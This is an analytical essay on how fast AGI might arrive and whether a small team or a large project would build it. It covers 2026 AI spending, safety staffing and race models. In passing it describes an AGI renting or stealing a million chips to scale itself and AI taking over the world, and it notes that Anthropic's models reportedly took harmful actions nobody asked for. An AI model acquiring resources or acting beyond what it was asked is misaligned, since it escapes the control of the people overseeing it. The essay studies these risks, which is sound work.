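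A small team would not have enough chips for everything Byrnes describes. He pictures superintelligence as something like a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann in constant communication. If each copy needs about one gaming chip to think at human speed, a million copies need about a million chips, and the team has ten or so. The team or its AGI would have to rent or steal the rest. Byrnes thinks an AGI could do this, because every chip it got would make it better at getting more. He may be right, but a sudden demand for a million chips would also be the first sign that outsiders could easily notice.

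His starting point also makes the gap look short. A new approach won't get much attention until it can do things that LLMs can't, and LLMs can do more every year. The better they get, the closer a new approach will be to superintelligence by the time people notice it. So progress in LLMs could shorten the warning time for an AGI built in a completely different way.

### What Byrnes said after the coding agents

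By February 2026, coding agents, which are LLMs that carry out long programming jobs with little supervision, had become much better. A software engineer who interviewed Byrnes that month said they could do in half an hour what would have taken him a whole weekend. Byrnes had not used the agents himself but believed the reports. He admitted that he would probably have expected less progress if forced to guess in advance.

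He also stopped saying that LLMs would plateau, noting that chess engines keep getting better at chess too. He now claimed that LLMs would never match the brain in some particular respects. He said the agents were good at programming because the internet is full of code and AI companies pay enormous sums for special training data. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, would be worse at using it than he was.

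Byrnes's main example is a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of LLMs in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new data from people. He doubts that they would develop anything like science, although humanity did so without outside help. An LLM stores most of its knowledge in its weights, which are numbers set during training, and can hold only a limited amount of new material in the text it is working on. It could perhaps invent one new mathematical concept, but he does not think it could spend months building further concepts on it.

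The host suggested letting the model take notes and retraining it every few days. Byrnes thought the model would learn its own mistakes along with everything else and gradually get worse, unless the training somehow favoured ideas that led to good results. Such training might work, but he expected it to make the AI more and more ruthless. He still thought the next paradigm would go from almost unknown to superintelligent in a year or two, or less.

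These answers defend Byrnes's view partly by making it harder to test. He has a broad idea of what counts as similar to the training data. For example, he thinks LLMs can solve new mathematical olympiad problems because they have seen solutions to tens of thousands of old ones, and the number of techniques is limited. But most of what people do at work is similar to earlier work in that sense, so LLMs could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks and still fail in the sealed box. Byrnes would bet, without much confidence, against LLMs taking over 80% of today's salaried jobs. If he lost that bet, a large project would have come very close to AGI first, whether or not he is right about the brain.

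### Why nobody has found it yet

The most natural objection is that if a much more powerful paradigm existed, somebody would already have found it. AI companies spend heavily on research and would profit greatly from a better method. Byrnes answers that some things are hard to find. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, though the proof may still turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a fairly simple framework.

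A related objection is that profitable technologies rarely improve suddenly. Byrnes concedes this, but lists inventions that people could apparently have made much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak examples, because nobody was spending billions of dollars on better suitcases. His other example, the nuclear chain reaction, is stronger, though he calls it only arguable. Nobody could have built one before physicists understood the nucleus, and he thinks progress in AI may likewise depend on some missing piece of understanding.

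Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued about the same thing in September 2021, using the Wright brothers as an example. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger asked whether the Wrights had known a secret, meaning something important that almost nobody else knew and that gave them an advantage. Christiano thought they had known a little that others didn't, but that the first aeroplane was nearly worthless until other people had improved it a great deal. He thought this was also why so few people were trying to build one. He said that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on it when the reward is bigger. He expected AGI to come from a giant industry because it would be worth a fortune.

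Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work. But he thought that 20 or 200 people can sometimes do that work, and that there isn't always an earlier version that does most of the same things. The Wrights built prototypes before 1903, but none that flew 80% slower. An hour before Fermi's reactor in Chicago first sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite could not quite sustain one. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation could hide a dangerous technology's early value. For example, a company might have an AI that could drive a car perfectly, but the world might end before regulators approved the car.

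Christiano's reply applies to both claims. He argued that if some AI could take over the world in a day, years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that the earlier one would have taken over first. This seems right for technologies that improve steadily, but it depends on AGI being one of them. Bensinger objected that the size of a physical effect doesn't depend on what people are used to. Someone in 1800 who learned that a new kind of physics would make it possible to destroy a city could not have worked out the size of the explosion from the history of gunpowder.

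Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took a position between them. If one technology in twenty has a huge effect as soon as it arrives, he would start by giving AI a 5% chance of doing the same, and raise that estimate only if he saw something as new as nuclear physics had been. He chose one in twenty as an illustration, without counting cases. He saw nothing that new in AI, but Byrnes thinks the algorithm of the cortex would be that new.

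Counts of jumps depend heavily on who does the counting. In a comment on the published exchange *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a reader reproduced a table that marks whether each technology's history plausibly contains a jump. The table lists a big jump for aviation, credited to the Wrights, who were "more analytical and capable than any before them", and probably none for ceramics. But the size of aviation's jump depends on the measure. It is enormous for whether a person can fly under control, but small for how many passengers or bombs an aeroplane can carry. The speed claim needs a jump in the second kind of measure.

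The same reader lists several simple tricks of physics and chemistry that had large effects, including the Hall–Héroult process for making aluminium. Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, discovered it independently in 1886. This supports the small-team claim, because many people wanted cheap aluminium and two young men with little money found out how to make it. It also gives Christiano some support, because when a discovery is valuable and within reach, several people are likely to make it at about the same time, so it is hard for one of them to get far ahead.

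Events since 2021 mostly fit what Christiano expected of mainstream AI. He predicted poor coding assistants followed by slightly better ones, and huge investment, and both have happened. Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a big leap in coding assistants would surprise him much, so their progress is little evidence against him. It is also little evidence against Byrnes, because the paradigm he has in mind would earn almost nothing until very late.

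Christiano's argument also has a weakness, because it depends on how broadly one defines a field. Many people in 1903 worked on flight if balloons and airships count, but few worked on heavier-than-air machines, and fewer still on how to control them. Similarly, AI today is a crowded field, but only five people may be working on the particular approach that leads to AGI. After a surprise, one can always find a definition narrow enough to make the field look empty. So the argument can't rule out a surprise from a neglected area of AI, though it is a reason to think one less likely when many well-paid people are searching those areas.

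### Whether the first version would be weak

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made what is probably a better objection, which doesn't depend on LLMs becoming superintelligent. He argues that any new paradigm will have a weaker version first, before anyone has found the most efficient way to run it. The weaker version will need far more computing power, so it will first become useful in a very large data centre. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

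He doubts that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters about modern LLMs, but they still took many years of research to develop. A new method might initially need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would have to remove that inefficiency gradually. They could also combine the new method with LLMs, which would make progress smoother.

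Greenblatt also reads the history of AlphaZero differently. Computers took years to pass through the human range in chess and go. He estimates that taking AlphaZero from a skilled player to far beyond the best would require 30 to 300 times as much computing power, if its developers had designed it well for each level. At the high end of that estimate, a team that had reached human level with ten H100s would need 3,000 of them for the same length of time. For AI in general, he expects slower gains than AlphaZero's at the point where it matches the best people. A small team might therefore discover the paradigm but need a large team's money to finish developing it.

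Byrnes had written in the essay that he could not see what would hold the new paradigm back. He argued that an obstacle would have to let the system look like a clear step towards AGI, but then keep it from becoming superintelligent through hundreds of person-years of further work. Greenblatt suggests that the inefficiency of the early versions could be this obstacle. In his reply to Greenblatt, Byrnes said he expected that adding imitation would hinder the new paradigm. A person who hears a sentence she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would get in her way. In July 2026 he added to the essay that the long series of improvements to LLMs comes largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and that brain-like AGI would not share this dependence.

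Another commenter pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many parts that were useful before the rest existed, and people who copy some of them should get some of the benefit. But engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. Someone who takes a steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the inventors of steam engines started with crude ones that worked.

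The histories of the steam engine and the atomic bomb suggest that a first version is more likely to be strong when its designers already understand the theory behind it. Thomas Savery patented his steam pump in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of heat engines until 1824. In between, engineers improved their engines largely by trial and error, and the early ones wasted most of their fuel. The designers of the bomb had the theory first and could calculate roughly what would happen, so the first one they tested was already devastating. Deep learning has developed much more like the steam engine. Byrnes's scenario is more plausible if researchers come to understand how the cortex learns than if they stumble on something that only partly works.

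Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree more about who will get there first than about speed. Greenblatt expects the dangerous period to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's estimate of two years or less. But Greenblatt expects the development to happen in enormous data centres. If so, the claim that a small team will make the breakthrough is false, even if the claim about speed is nearly true.

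Large laboratories could also copy a small team's idea and scale it up before the team does. Byrnes thinks they probably won't notice it in time. The researchers he worries about publish openly, but their small demonstrations don't improve LLMs, so hardly anyone pays attention. In the interview he compared their work to a better heat tile, which is a real advance for rockets but useless to anyone who builds aeroplanes. He thinks that even if the laboratories did notice, their huge data centres would give them little advantage over a team that needs ten chips, and more people working on the idea would only make everything happen faster.

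That answer is convincing only if his estimate of the computing power is right. If the new paradigm benefits from more chips, as nearly every successful AI method has so far, a company with a hundred thousand of them could build on a promising paper and within weeks be far ahead of the team that wrote it. A few people inside such a company might also make the discovery themselves, and the rest of the world would then get no more warning than if a small independent team had made it.

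### A small discovery that starts a large project

The bomb itself began with a small team. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin with equipment that fitted on a table, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The Manhattan Project then turned the discovery into a weapon, first tested six and a half years after the Berlin experiment.

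LLMs have a similar history. In 2017, eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published the transformer, the kind of neural network LLMs depend on. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. Anyone could read the paper, but people with money for computers made the best use of it. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, almost six years after the paper.

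If a few people make the discovery and a large project turns it into something powerful, the small-team claim is true only of the discovery. A regulator who watched only the big companies would miss the discovery but might still see the data centres being built. The warning time can start once people understand what the discovery means, and it lasts until the large project succeeds.

People do not always recognise a discovery's importance quickly. Physicists everywhere knew about fission within weeks of its publication in early 1939, but Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at only about 10% that year, and Roosevelt did not approve a serious programme until October 1941. By then, nearly three of the six and a half years between the publication and the first atomic bombs had passed. The transformer's importance was even less obvious at first, because it looked like a better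 way to translate text.

Much of the remaining delay came from construction. The Manhattan Project had to build new kinds of factories. Byrnes notes, in explaining why the next paradigm could move faster, that the companies behind LLMs had to build giant data centres and train many experts. Both exist now, so a company that reads about a promising new method tomorrow could try it on a hundred thousand chips once its engineers had rewritten the code. A very large training run takes a few months. A small discovery could therefore still lead to a large project, as in 1938 and 2017, but with a warning time closer to six months than to six years.

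The amount of warning also depends on whether the discoverers publish. If they do, every large laboratory learns of the method at once, and each has reason to hurry because it knows the others have too. If they keep it secret but need more computers, they have to convince an investor or an employer, and word may get out. Hahn and Strassmann, for example, could not have built a bomb with their tabletop equipment even if they had kept fission secret. The world would get no warning only if a team could both keep its discovery secret and finish the work with what it already had.

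## Which model AI development resembles in 2026

The leading AI companies of 2026 expect to need more computers than they already have. They are spending far more on new ones than the Manhattan Project ever spent, and their public financial reports show roughly how much. In its spending, AI development plainly fits the large-project model. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to much else about AI development, though, and small teams can now afford to repeat results that only a giant company could afford a few years ago.

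### Spending

American GDP ran at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, as Richter reported in *Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth* (2026). The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would therefore be about $132 billion a year. Using other GDP figures changes this result little. The official revision in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) adds about $0.2 billion, and the $32.2 trillion that UA.News' *US debt to external creditors exceeds GDP* (2026) gives for the year to September lowers it to $129 billion.

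In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending (buildings, machines and other lasting equipment) that four technology companies forecast in October.

| Company | Forecast for 2026 (billions of dollars) | Multiple of $132 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 1.7 |
| Google | 195–205 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 1.3 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 1.0–1.1 |
| All four | 720–740 | 5.5–5.6 |

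Each of the four companies is spending at least as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did. Together they spent over $210 billion between July and September, more than a project at 0.4% of GDP would spend in a year and a half. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because other firms were late delivering data-centre capacity.

These sums cover much more than AGI research. Amazon's include warehouses, all four companies also pay for ordinary computing, and many of the new chips run existing models for customers instead of training new ones. The companies also spend worldwide, while the benchmark is a share of American GDP. Still, if 18% of the total went to developing more capable AI, that would match the Manhattan Project's peak. The companies do not publish how much they spend on that work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion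 on computing in 2024, some $5 billion of it on research and training. That share is far above 18%, but OpenAI now serves many more customers, and the four companies in the table also run other businesses.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which shows one laboratory's costs in more detail. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. That half comes to roughly $100 billion a year, or three-quarters of the 0.4% benchmark. Adding this amount to the table would count some money twice, because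 Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Most of this is still a promise. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still has about $131 billion on hand, nearly as much as it has ever raised. It took in another $33 billion from customers in the first nine months of 2026. The Manhattan Project had no customers and needed only one government's continued support. An AI company has to keep selling products, so it could run short of money long before AGI, but those products also let outsiders see its progress.

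### Data centres, training runs and staff

The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's ranking put at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch can track such sites partly through satellite images and building permits because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

A site of that size can run about half a million recent chips. If they worked on one model for three months at a third of their top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 150 times as many as GPT-4's training took. This is a rough calculation of what the site could do, and companies rarely disclose how much computation their training runs use. Epoch estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, about 25 times the figure for GPT-4. The ten H100s that Byrnes imagines for a small team would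 need more than nine thousand years to do what Colossus 2 could do in three months. A small team could therefore win only by using a very different method from those of the big laboratories.

Staff numbers look much less like the Manhattan Project's. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The later figure is about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 130,000. But most of those 130,000 people built and ran factories. Anthropic's payroll leaves out the people who make its chips and build its data centres, so a count of everyone whose work goes into a leading model would be far higher.

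Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of a project's size. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This doesn't show that research is going 45 times as fast, since much of that code may be unimportant and experiments still have to wait for chips. But a laboratory could plausibly shrink to a few dozen people while its computing bill kept growing, and it would still be a large project because hardly anyone else could pay that bill.

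### Many owners and few secrets

One general, Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project, and nobody has that kind of authority over AI. AktienCheck's German investor guide *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* ("The 730-Billion-Dollar Battle", 2026) lists Oracle, SpaceX and Nebius alongside the four companies in the table. The rivals also depend on each other. Anthropic's large suppliers include Google's parent company and SpaceX, which owns xAI, although both sell models that compete with Claude.

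Like the Allies, AI companies hurry because they fear a rival, so the wartime comparison holds up well in that respect. Anthropic's rivals are close, though, unlike the German bomb programme. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve the next AI, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

Knowledge of AI is much more widespread than knowledge of nuclear physics was in 1944. Chessen and Martell argue that AI methods have spread around the world so fast since 2017 that nobody can now contain them, and that trying to would mostly slow down the United States. This is truer of the basic approach than of the newest training methods, which laboratories mostly keep secret. Even so, the public can learn a great deal. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, is nearly 440 pages long and lists 88 risk factors, the first of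 which is that the company's models have taken harmful actions that nobody asked for.

The large AI projects of 2026 give the public far more warning than the Manhattan Project did, but they mostly show that people are trying to build AGI. Spending reflects how much investors hope for, and it would be much the same whether AGI were two years away or twenty, at least until investors lost patience.

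### What the American government has committed itself to

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment the highest priority in defence supply. This was less like the original Manhattan Project than the name suggests, because the government would have paid private firms to go faster. The recommendation was not binding, since the commission can only advise.

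Aschenbrenner's forecast, published five months earlier, was closer to the Manhattan Project model. He expected the core research team of a few hundred people to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028, while the project built a trillion-dollar computing cluster. The first of those dates has arrived and no such move has become public, but the forecast period has two more years to run, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

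Some critics accepted nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises, including huge investment, AGI and its military importance, but doubted that a state project had to follow. They compared AI with electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet no government took over the whole electrical industry to keep it secret, and the same is true of steel, explosives and computers. Governments usually buy from an open industry and keep only the last few steps secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees nearly the whole chain of production. On this view, a model is a raw material that becomes a weapon only when someone adds tools and secret information. Aschenbrenner's own figures partly support this view. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems, while Devin, a start-up's software agent, solved 14% to 23%.

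The electricity comparison has a weakness. If a few engineers can build the surrounding software in a few months, that software won't keep a rival state out for long. The training cluster is harder to copy, and like a uranium enrichment plant, it is expensive and easy to find. A government that wanted to deny AGI to an enemy would therefore have reason to control the largest data centres and guard the finished models against theft. But it might act too late, because if officials aren't alarmed until AGI exists, many others may already have the chips and methods needed to build it. Officials are more likely to be alarmed early if AI can do many ordinary jobs for a few years before it can do AI research.

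So far the American government has acted more as the critics expected. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission commits the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for scientific research, and does not require it to build AGI. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is making a computer replica of its main fusion experiment, Argonne National Laboratory will host two AI supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle, and Oak Ridge expects one new machine in 2026 and another in 2028. The mission's critics say that it took money from other science and gave researchers only six weeks to write proposals, which were not sent out for peer review.

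The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The government promised even less than the companies did, since Trump's part was mainly to name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment makes a senior official responsible for the subject but doesn't give the government a laboratory. The companies still own the chips, employ the researchers and decide what to train.

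### The falling price of old results

A small team in 2026 can do things that required a leading laboratory a few years ago. In 2019 OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model of about the same ability in three hours for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, because chips, training text and methods all improved.

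The price of using a model has fallen even faster. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* found that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents within two years. Epoch AI found that, across several tests, the price of reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. These are prices for running a finished model. Lower prices help a small team use AI but are little evidence of whether it could train a model.

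For training, the important number is how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this requirement had halved about every eight months for language models since 2012. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the improvements one by one and found a much smaller saving for small models, less than 100-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. They traced most of the remaining saving to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computation.

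Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and chip prices stay the same. At Ho's rate, a team could repeat it in five years for about $550,000, which a university group could afford. At the fastest rate that Gundlach's figure for small models allows, it would still cost $12 million. Gundlach's result also suggests that large projects gain most from new methods, because some methods deliver their full benefit only at a scale that small teams cannot reach. If that holds for future methods too, progress in algorithms alone will not put small teams on an equal footing with large ones.

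Small teams can also avoid training a model from scratch by using an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone with suitable computers can run and change it. Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones in late 2024, and about three months behind, on average, in a different comparison a year later. Scores from September 2026 still show a clear gap, though a gap in points does not convert neatly into months. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Xiaomi claimed 46 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the best open model.

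A short lag is weaker evidence about small teams than it seems, because the developers of strong open models are mostly well-funded firms, including the giant electronics company Xiaomi. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, became famous for training its V3 model in 2024 on about $5.6 million worth of rented computing, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Some followers may also learn directly from the leaders. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably included other laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers. That share comes to around $2 billion of the $33 billion in revenue over nine months, though nobody knows how much of it paid for copying.

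### New laboratories with other ideas

The small-team model applies only if someone is trying approaches that the largest companies neglect, and several new laboratories are. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. By early 2025 it had about 20 employees, and it soon had about $3 billion. Yann LeCun, who regards LLMs as a dead end, left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves.

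Neither company fits the Kitty Hawk model. They have few people but a lot of money. At around $2.30 an hour each, $1 billion rents about 50,000 H100s for a year, 5,000 times as many as Byrnes thinks the right idea would need. Their founders are also famous, so rivals and governments know whom to watch. Safe Superintelligence does resemble his scenario in one worrying way, which is that outsiders have little evidence of its progress. It has no products, and 20 people can keep a secret more easily than 5,000.

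Some research on other designs is also cheap. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published a network with 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical LLM. She could train it in a few days on four H100 chips, and it solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. She had trained it only on puzzles of that kind, so it was far from general intelligence, and the best large models have since solved nearly all of the puzzles. But for a while it beat many large models from much richer developers, on a test that many of those developers cared about.

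Chessen and Martell propose public funding for AI approaches that companies neglect, partly so that China does not surprise the United States by succeeding with a different approach. Such a programme would help small teams with new ideas, and officials would at least know who some of those teams were.

### Repeating a result and reaching it first

Nearly all the evidence about falling costs concerns results that someone had already achieved. Repeating a result is easier because the follower knows that it is possible and roughly which method works, and can often learn from a published paper or the leader's own model. A simple formula gives the delay. If the leader spent C, the follower has B, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the follower has to wait

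log(C/B) / log(k) years.

If a leader spends $1 billion on a model and the cost of matching it falls 2.5-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, a team with $1 million can match it after seven and a half years. The wait is three years if the cost falls tenfold a year and seventeen if it falls 1.5-fold. Meanwhile, the leader benefits from the same cheaper chips and better methods, and still has a thousand times as much to spend. Falling costs alone therefore never put the small team ahead. To get ahead, it needs an idea that the leader lacks or ignores. The best recent evidence that this can happen is a puzzle-solving system.

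A pause by the leading companies could put AGI within reach of more groups. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace its progress, though Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. If the large companies all stopped for two years just short of AGI while methods kept improving at Ho's rate, the last step would take an eighth of the computation, and many more groups could afford it. Most of them would still be wealthy companies, but they would include some that had never agreed to stop.

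## How much safety work a large project can be expected to do

A two-year pause would let outsiders catch up, but it would also give the large companies two more years for safety work, which they could easily afford. How much safety work a large project does depends on its budget, the share that goes to safety, the time left before AGI, and whether the project can delay AGI if that time is too short.

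The first three multiply:

safety spending = annual budget × safety share × years available

A project that spends $100 billion a year, gives 3% of it to safety and sees AGI coming eighteen months ahead would spend $4.5 billion on late safety work. Delaying AGI by six months would add another $1.5 billion. A small team with $5 million a year that gave half of it to safety for six months would spend $1.25 million. Even if the large project gave only 0.1% of its budget to safety, it would spend $150 million over the eighteen months, 120 times as much as the small team.

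Money is a poor measure of progress, though. If alignment work is hard to divide among many people, six more months may help far more than another billion dollars, and a project's freedom to delay would then matter more than its budget.

### Staff and spending

The leading laboratories don't publish how many people work on safety. When they refused to tell Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count their safety staff from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to her March 2026 column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

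The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who try to keep chatbots from harming vulnerable users, so the number working on alignment is probably much lower. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low. Anthropic said that all its main teams do safety work, and that many more than the 119 people Glass.ai found there spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. None of the three companies offered a better number. Even if the true total were three times as high, the share would be only about 10%.

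Roughly 1,000 people outside the companies worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, about half on technical research and half on policy, governance and advocacy. This count leaves out academics who study the same problems under other names, and it includes some organisations that also do other work. Outsiders may therefore outnumber the companies' own safety staff by nearly three to one, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

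There is no reliable public total for safety spending. If each of the 373 insiders cost $1 million a year and each of the 1,000 outsiders cost $200,000, the total would be a little under $600 million a year. These per-person costs are guesses, but even twice that total would be tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that technology companies are spending on data centres.

Counting staff and their salaries leaves out computing power, which may be the larger expense. OpenAI needs about a fifth more computing power because of the monitoring it introduced in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A fifth of the $7 billion that OpenAI probably spent on computing in 2024 would be $1.4 billion, more than twice the guess for everyone's salaries, and its computing bill has grown since. However, monitoring mainly catches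 bad behaviour in existing systems, so a company could spend billions on it and still not know how to align a much more capable system.

### What keeps the share small

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI's total was growing fast, so the team's share of it would soon have become small. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year. Leike complained as he left that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

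Rapid growth can shrink safety's share of a project's workforce even if nobody decides to cut it. Across the field, the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year up to 2025. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026. If a safety team grew at the field's rate while its company grew at Anthropic's, its share of the workforce would fall by more than half every year.

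Hiring faster is hard because experienced safety researchers are scarce, and many of the people a company could hire already work on the problem elsewhere. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. The median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. A company that hires such a person gains an expert, but the total amount of safety work may hardly change, and the public may lose an independent critic.

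Safety teams also compete for staff and chips with teams whose results are much easier to see. A better model can bring in revenue within weeks, while a disaster that safety work prevented never appears in the accounts. Even managers who care about both will therefore have better evidence for spending more on the model.

In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice-president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes this as part of a long series of departures and disbanded teams. The merger may not be bad for safety, since safety researchers who work closely with the people building models can influence a design early. But safety staff now answer to someone who has to produce better models.

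David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. He said that the AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that the problem was their culture more than any particular rule. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* agrees, and finds Anthropic's culture better than OpenAI's but still inadequate. Robinson's complaint deserves some weight because his job was to describe the risks of each major release, though people who resign in protest are not a typical sample of employees.

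### A model of the race

Competition is probably the main reason a rich project might refuse to delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this competition. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

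Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the weaker team takes no precautions. Its score is then 0.5, so the leader can win only if its own level of precautions, *s*, is below 0.3. With *s* just under that limit, the chance of disaster is just over 70%. If the leader chose *s* = 0.5, its score would drop to 0.3, the weaker team would win, and disaster would be certain. The leader therefore has to take large risks itself to get the safest outcome available.

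A rival's willingness to be that reckless depends on how much it hates to lose. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, *e*. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe AI at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 1, the weaker team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it has no reason to hold back. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its safety at

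*s* = (capability gap) / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the leader can keep *s* at 0.6. To beat it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3. That would give it less than a 30% chance of a safe AI, worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win gives a 60% chance of something it values at 0.5, which is worth exactly 0.3. It has nothing to gain by cutting corners. Once *e* is down to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe.

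In this model, a bigger budget helps safety only by increasing a team's lead. A project with $100 billion a year can be careful without much risk of being overtaken if it has no close rival, but not if another project with the same budget is at almost the same level.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk before anyone knows which team will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more, compared with cutting corners. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

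| Teams | What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | Everyone's | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | Nobody's capability | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Only its own | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | Everyone's | 83% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case considered here. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

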